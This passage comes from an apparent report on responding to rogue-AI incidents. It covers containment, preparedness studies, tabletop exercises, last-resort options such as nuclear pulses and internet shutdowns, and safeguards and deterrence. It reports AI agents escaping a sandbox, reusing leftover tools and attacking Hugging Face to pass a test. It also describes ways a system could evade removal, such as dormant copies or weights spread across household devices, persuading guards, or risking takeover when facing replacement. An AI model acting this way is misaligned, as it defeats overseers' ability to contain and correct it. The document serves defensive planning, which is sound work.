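A contained system may still exist, either switched off or running somewhere it can do no harm. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders then lift the restrictions, they essentially return to where they were before containment. In the model, one dormant copy that restarts after everyone has stopped looking would become 1,000 copies in about 69 hours, undoing two weeks of work.

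Something similar happened at OpenAI in July on a small scale, when agents got back into a rebuilt system using tools that earlier agents had left behind. The problem came back without any agent having to hide a copy of itself. The seventh practice that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.

Gruetzemacher describes a more elaborate way for an agent to return. It could split its weights among many household devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program found reports that governments were lifting restrictions, it would reassemble the weights and restart the agent. Gruetzemacher concedes that the agent would run very slowly. It would also first have to steal passwords to a large number of devices. This would be difficult for present systems. A complete copy on a forgotten server, set to restart on a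 timer, would achieve the same result much more easily.

Neutralising an accident may only require switching off whatever let the systems coordinate. An adversary is harder to remove because it may try to deceive or persuade the people removing it, and because no search can prove that nothing is left. Even OpenAI at first overlooked one running version of its own model in July. The surest method is to keep the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anybody would do this unless the incident had come close to an existential catastrophe. People would also be strongly tempted to reconnect if the system had been silent for weeks.

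Recovery can begin while some restrictions remain. For example, a government might restore electricity but leave networks disconnected. But every extra day of neutralisation adds to the damage, because modern supply chains depend on computers, and shops and pharmacies could run short of goods after several days. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it leaves people free to govern themselves and change course later, which a government would fail to do if it restored every service but kept its emergency powers.

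### Plans that exist and plans that don't

RAND examined how ready governments and companies were in July 2025. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found gaps at each stage:

- **Detection:** There was no agreement on which abilities or warning signs to look for, and detection relied heavily on tests by the developers themselves.
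- **Escalation:** Nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment:** Firewalls and malware scanners might not be enough, and other measures could fail if a system had gained many resources before anyone noticed.

They recommended shared definitions, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers and regular drills. Some of this has since begun. In their guidance, the American agencies advise companies to hold drills and score the severity of incidents, but the guidance is voluntary. It also lists a system of severity scores as a subject for future work, so there are still no agreed thresholds.

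In their "playbook" for loss of control, Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. An ordinary malfunction could trigger it, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They conclude that people should act as if a loss of control is always possible and try to hold it off indefinitely. That would take detailed study of the threats, rules about where companies may use AI, testing, monitoring, and emergency plans that are broad and easy to put into effect.

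The playbook argues persuasively that something will eventually go wrong, but it gives little indication of when. If the chance of losing control were a constant 1% a year, there would still be a 37% chance of getting through a century without it happening. Better safeguards would improve those odds. The playbook also says an emergency plan is necessary but doesn't provide one, so an official who turned to it in a crisis would not learn whom to call.

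*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding advanced AI to China's existing national system for emergencies of all kinds. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI. The guidelines define four levels of severity and use the same four phases as Chinese disaster law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

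Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require a "frontier safety policy" from each leading developer. The company would state in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. They also suggest that data-centre companies watch for signs of AI systems copying themselves. In an emergency, developers would withdraw the model and computing companies would cut off the hardware it needs to spread.

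The advantage of this approach is that the officials, chain of command and legal powers already exist, so nobody has to set them up during a crisis. But most of the proposal concerns prevention and monitoring. Zhang and colleagues compare it to rules for fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes, and accept that response and recovery need further measures. Existing Chinese rules also focus mainly on what AI systems write and on ordinary security, so a local official with long experience of floods might not know how to look for copies of a model.

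### RAND's exercise with a rogue AI

RAND has also watched people try to manage such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, begun in spring 2025, in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom took part in the fourth exercise. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, so the results reflect how analysts think as much as how governments behave.

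In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had struck cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had occurred around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

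The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive measures. These findings suggest that a government could make the dangerous mistake of responding to a runaway program by threatening the country whose help it most needs.

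Players unsurprisingly asked who the attacker was, since the scenario withheld this. The more useful finding is that their responses to different possible attackers were mutually exclusive. A week of uncertainty was also realistic, because OpenAI took about a week to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have taken over, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Some players also wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be a threat, but others pointed out that people might wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

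Many players thought the United States could not respond effectively to an attack like this, and that it might be nearly impossible for anyone to do so once agents had spread so far. Their doubts don't show whether containment would work, because the exercise tested decisions rather than techniques. Nobody had to disconnect a real data centre or find a hidden copy, and the designers had decided beforehand that the agents would spread. Testing the techniques would require drills on real equipment, with a harmless program in place of the agent.

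RAND has since held similar exercises in Europe with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Officials made up a much larger share of the players than in the American exercises. But the crisis began with criminals exploiting a government-backed model, so the exercises at first tested how governments handle misuse.

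### Copies in other countries

Gruetzemacher concludes that if copies were running abroad, no country could manage a major incident without either getting other governments' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. Even one missing partner would matter. At the invented rates from the earlier calculation, if 100 of the 1,000 copies were in a country where nobody removed them, they would multiply to 1,000 in about 23 hours, however well everyone else was doing. The other countries could cut their network links to that one, but this would also cut off its banks, its businesses and any officials there who were trying to help.

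Players in all four of RAND's American exercises wanted a private channel to China for this purpose, set up in advance. The hotline that Amodei credits the White House with creating partly meets this need, but it will help only if whoever picks up the phone can explain what has happened and has some authority to act.

Chatham House (2026), a British international affairs institute, recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements that set limits on unacceptable risks and that governments could adopt within days of a crisis. It would also give national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, whereas most now only advise or monitor. The institutes are well suited to this role because their staff understand the models, but they would need money, clear legal authority and oversight.

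Cooperation between experts can start sooner than cooperation between governments. Chatham House cites the response to WannaCry, a malicious program that spread worldwide in 2017, as a case where direct contact between technical experts was important. Engineers who already know and trust each other can exchange the addresses of infected machines in minutes. But they can't order a foreign power company to disconnect a building. Whether a government would give that order on another government's word depends on political will at the time, and Chatham House accepts that its own draft agreements have the same limitation.

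## Last-resort global measures and preparation in advance

If a country would not remove copies of a rogue AI running there, other governments would have to decide what they could do without its help. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic options: setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing another AI to fight the first. The paper assumes that the rogue AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and is an imminent threat to the US government and to people generally.

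Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of extinction, considered only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach. That excludes most of what responders would try first, such as cutting the power to a data centre. He also left out missile strikes on power stations, which he judged too hard to carry out globally, and anything that needs long negotiations with other countries. The paper covers only last resorts, so it can't show that nothing would work against a rogue AI.

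### A nuclear explosion in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the ground produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, or HEMP. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons out of molecules in the upper air. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and they give off an intense burst of radio energy. The blast doesn't reach the ground, but every wire below picks up the pulse as an antenna would.

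The first and fastest part of the pulse does the most damage to electronics. It peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which can be enough to destroy small components attached to it. Longer wires pick up more. A bigger bomb hardly helps, because the peak stops rising once the bomb is above a certain size.

Buildings weaken the pulse a good deal. A windowless building with metal siding cuts it tenfold, so the same antenna indoors would pick up only about 50 volts. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody can know what a pulse would do to real equipment without setting one off.

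The attack would also take many weapons. Each explosion produces a field above 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They couldn't all go off at once, because the upper air has to recover after each explosion, and nobody knows how long that takes. A system that survived the first explosions could use the gaps to prepare for the next.

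The best-known real example is Starfish Prime, an American test in 1962. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* describes a 1.45-megaton bomb that exploded 250 miles above the Pacific and knocked out streetlights and telephones in Hawaii. The damage on the ground was fairly modest. According to Power Magazine, 36 strings of streetlights failed and some burglar alarms went off. Satellites were hit harder, with at least a third of the 24 then in orbit damaged, according to the American Physical Society.

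Experts disagree about what an electromagnetic pulse would do to a modern power grid. In 2004 a commission set up by Congress warned that a single attack could degrade at least 70% of America's electrical service, as Physics Today's *US electricity grid still vulnerable to electromagnetic pulses* recounts. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works with the power companies, concluded that long, nationwide blackouts were unlikely, though substantial disruption was possible, according to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. Members of a defence task force replied in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) that the country would stay unprotected if officials relied on EPRI's methods.

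Neither outcome would help much against a rogue AI. If EPRI is right, the system's electricity would soon come back. If the commission is right, the system might lose most of its power, but so would hospitals and water pumps, and many data centres have backup generators and thicker walls than the average house. Vermeer argues that the attack would make sense only if it weakened the AI's ability to threaten people more than people's ability to fight back. If the AI's machines can survive the attack or restart from backups, it could easily weaken people more.

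The danger of nuclear war is worse still. Vermeer writes that the launch would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike unless other governments understood and believed what the United States was doing. They would be partly right, since the aim would be to cripple infrastructure on their territory. Warning them first might prevent retaliation, but only if they believed that a rival was launching dozens of nuclear missiles for everyone's benefit and that the rogue AI had not faked the message. Only a state with a large nuclear arsenal could attempt this, and Vermeer doubts that it is viable at all. If officials knew where the dangerous computers were, they could cut the power to them instead.

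### A network with no central switch

A less violent measure would be to shut down the internet to try to stop a rogue system from copying itself to new machines and its copies from working together. This would be difficult because the internet consists of roughly 200,000 separate networks, and engineers designed it to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considers three ways to shut the internet down.

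One option is to attack the **border gateway protocol**, which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. If the largest "backbone" companies all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Small versions of this have happened by accident, and according to Vox, a protocol error caused Facebook's large outage in 2021. But most of the backbone companies are probably outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might reverse it automatically. Even if the shutdown worked, a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

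Another method is to attack the **domain name system**, which turns memorable names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, the top level of the directory, through nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the most practical of the three methods for an American government. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Local copies of the directory would keep many names working at first, but after about a day most lookups would fail. However, the system is, in Vermeer's words, "a solution to a human problem", and the people trying to remove the AI need it far more than the AI does, since a program can store the numerical addresses and carry on.

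The third way is to **disconnect the physical links**. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and networks exchange traffic in buildings called internet exchange points. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting everything is infeasible because there are over 1,000 exchanges and over 600 cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and large companies' private links.

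A partial shutdown that left only slow connections might still be useful, because it would slow the copying of a model. If the model's weights take up one terabyte, a copy takes about 13 minutes to arrive over a link of 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days over a satellite link of 10 megabits a second. The shutdown would do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating, because a message of a few hundred words gets through almost any connection.

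Any of these methods would also disrupt banks, traffic control, emergency services and the control systems of factories and power stations. None of them would remove the AI, so people would still have to find and delete the copies while the internet was down, and coordinate the search by other means. The option barely passes Vermeer's test of what the United States could do alone, because a more complete shutdown would require more foreign companies and governments to take part.

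### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of program that could fight a rogue AI on the computers it had taken over. The first is "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the AI. They could do this without locating or analyzing the AI. But they would also slow down everyone else's computers, and they would have to keep changing themselves so that the AI couldn't delete them.

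The second is a "hunter/killer AI", which would search for copies of the rogue system and remove them. This is much more precise, but the hunter would have to break into other people's computers and outwit a capable opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible, because the restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it lose. *Option control* discusses a stronger hypothesis, that a superintelligent agent could be stopped from gaining a decisive advantage only by another superintelligent agent. If that is true, a hunter weak enough to be safe would be useless against a superintelligent rogue system.

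The hunter would have an advantage in computing power. A government could give it whole data centres, whereas a rogue AI might have to rely on stolen machines. This could make up for some of the restrictions on the hunter, provided that the rogue had not taken over data centres of its own.

An obvious precaution is to build a kill switch into either program. Vermeer treats this as optional for the vermin, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. He also thinks people desperate enough to release such programs might not care much about cleaning up afterwards. Vox compares releasing them to Australia's introduction of cane toads in the 1930s, which did little to the beetles the toads were supposed to eat and killed many other species. Nate Soares, whose early work on shutdown buttons found that they fail easily, told Vox he was even more sceptical than Vermeer about using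 AI against AI.

Nobody has built these tools, but Vermeer still rates them as relatively more likely to work than the other two options. An American agency working with a leading AI company would be the most likely to try building them. Other countries might object to an American program breaking into their computers, and might not be able to distinguish it from the AI it was targeting. Gruetzemacher would use such tools later, to remove a system that responders had already contained, because the tools can't quickly cut off its power and computing.

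Vermeer suggests combining the three measures, starting with the tools, then shutting down the internet, and using the nuclear option last. But the measures interfere with each other. A hunter can't chase copies across a disconnected network, and a nuclear pulse might destroy the data centres that give the hunter its advantage. Vermeer told Vox that the world is not prepared for a malevolent AI spread across the globe: "We have only bad options left to us."

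### Limits that intelligence can't remove

All of this assumes that the system has already spread. Vermeer and the engineer Chad Heitzenrater have also studied how to build reliable defences in advance. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, they argue that a superintelligence would still be subject to the limits of computation, information and physics, although many people imagine it could get past any barrier. They present this as a hypothesis to test and don't promise perfect protection.

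In one example, an AI called AIvan tries to read a secret message from Alice to Bob. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and adopt newer kinds of encryption. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a string of truly random symbols that they share in advance and use only once.

Suppose Alice wants to send the number 42 using a one-time pad, and the pad gives 85. She adds the digits separately and drops anything carried over, so 4 + 8 becomes 2, 2 + 5 becomes 7, and she sends 27. Bob subtracts the pad's digits the same way and gets 42. AIvan sees only 27. For each of the 100 possible two-digit messages, exactly one pad would have produced 27, and every pad was equally likely, so AIvan can't work out the message however clever it is.

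Most encryption is weaker than this because it relies on certain calculations taking too long in practice, and a cleverer attacker might find a shortcut. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues that computational complexity theory sets no practical bounds on what AI can do, because its results mainly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem. That is a fair objection to relying on computational difficulty, but it doesn't affect the one-time pad.

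Gruetzemacher applies the same approach to machines. Each robot could contain a chip that stops it unless a centre controlled by people regularly sends a valid digital signature. Nobody could forge the signature without the centre's secret key, and the robot's software could not override the chip. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown control that no hacker can reach, and require two people to be present to restart. The main weakness of the robot scheme is that an AI system that controlled a factory could build robots without the chip.

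### People and badly built systems

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that ordinary people have already beaten many of RAND's recommended safeguards. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, reached computers that had no connection to the internet. A shielded room doesn't help if somebody persuades a guard to open the door. Such safeguards fail because of people and procedures, not because anything breaks the laws of physics. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI similarly got out of an environment that was supposed to have no way out.

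Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an attacker could get around the mathematics by persuading people. They answer that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the attacker, especially if several people must approve an action. The forum post is most sympathetic to this part of their case. It cites informal experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and often, but not always, persuaded a human gatekeeper to release it.

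A hypothetical example shows how much detection matters. Suppose three people guard each of 100 sites, all three must agree before anyone gets in, and an AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of them. It has a 2.7% chance of getting into any one site. If it tries all 100 at once, it has about a 94% chance of getting into at least one. But if it has to try them one after another, and each failure has a 50% chance of raising the alarm, its chance of getting in before the first alarm is only about 5%. These figures assume that each guard decides independently. If a single fake order could fool all three, the AI's chances would be much higher.

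The post's other objections are harder to answer. Checking and rechecking every safeguard could take years, and AI may improve too quickly for that. There is also a huge amount to protect, from weapons and water supplies to self-driving cars. A superintelligence might invent a weapon that no existing safeguard was designed to stop. But the post also notes that these defences would work no matter who built the AI, even against a criminal using a downloaded model, whereas careful training protects only against the models that receive it.

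There is less work to do if fewer things are within an attacker's reach. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory recommend limiting how far critical functions are exposed to digital networks, instead of assuming that somebody can defend them there. For example, a valve that can only be turned by hand has no password that an attacker could steal. Companies connected so many valves to networks because manual ones are slower and more expensive to operate.

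### Two kinds of resilience

Gruetzemacher divides resilience into two kinds. The first makes a permanent takeover harder. Experts would list the conditions that must hold for people to be able to regain control, such as a working manual shutdown at every large power station, and engineers would then make sure each condition is met. This kind of resilience would also include closer monitoring of the equipment used to engineer diseases, which would hinder terrorists as well.

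The second kind limits the damage people would do to themselves by shutting things down. A country would need stocks of food and medicine, backup power and heating, and ways of distributing goods without computers. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

This second kind matters even if nobody ever orders a shutdown, because it affects whether leaders would be willing to order one. If stocks and backups halved the damage from a shutdown, it would be worth ordering at a lower chance of real danger, so leaders could act sooner and on weaker evidence. They would also act on more false alarms, which makes it more important to limit who may order a shutdown.

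Gruetzemacher argues that both kinds would also deter an AI system that was considering a takeover, by complicating its plans and making them less likely to succeed. This follows for a system that chooses the option with the highest expected value. If such a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued obedience at 20, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 20%. Reducing that chance from 30% to 10% through resilience would therefore make obedience the better option.

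But suppose the same system learns that its developers are about to replace it, and now values obedience at only 1. A 10% chance is then more than enough. Gruetzemacher notes that systems that expect to be replaced soon may take significant risks. So deterrence would be weakest when developers had found a fault and decided to act on it. A patient system might also respond to strong defences by behaving well until it had found a way around them, which would at least give people more time.

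The system must also believe that people will do what they threaten. A government could make the threat of a shutdown fairly convincing by practising one and stocking enough food. A threat to set off 100 nuclear weapons in space would not be convincing because, as Vox points out, an AI would probably know how bad such options are for people.

Deterrence does nothing about accidents, and may do little about systems that don't weigh their chances in this way. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, and some knowingly risked their own runs. Government food stockpiles would probably not have deterred them. Better barriers would have helped whatever the agents were thinking, which is a good reason to value resilience for the harm it prevents directly and to treat any deterrent effect as a bonus.

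### Which preparations are worth paying for

The measures differ most in what they cost when the danger turns out not to be real.

| Measure | What it needs | Cost of a false alarm | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulse | Dozens or hundreds of suitable weapons | Enormous, with a risk of nuclear war | None |
| Internet shutdown | Control of many companies, mostly foreign | Severe, and rising by the day | Few |
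| Hunter/killer AI | A capable AI that stays under control | Unknown | Perhaps ordinary computer security |
| Manual controls and authorised robots | New equipment, and rules that most countries follow | Small | Protection against hackers |
| Food, medicine and backup power | Money, storage and upkeep | Almost none | Storms, wars and epidemics |

Gruetzemacher says resilience is politically tractable and work on it could start immediately. This is true of food stocks and generators, which no powerful group has much reason to oppose, but less so of the rule for robots, which manufacturers in every major country would have to follow. Gruetzemacher does not estimate the total cost and says it is unclear which organisation could manage such an ambitious programme.

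Agreements made in advance would also widen the choice of emergency measures. Vermeer had to exclude anything that required long negotiations, but governments that had already negotiated could coordinate a response country by country, with far less damage than a nuclear pulse. He concludes that such planning is essential, and that the lack of good tools makes preventing the crisis even more important.

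Preparation could be worth its cost even without a crisis. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that frequent, fairly small AI accidents will offset some of the technology's benefits, so a country that handles them well could overtake one that built advanced AI first. This gives companies a selfish reason to keep backups and manual procedures, but much less reason to prepare for weeks without a network, because the accidents Jackson has in mind are far smaller than that. Governments would have to pay for most of those preparations, and according to Gruetzemacher, none has yet acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe.
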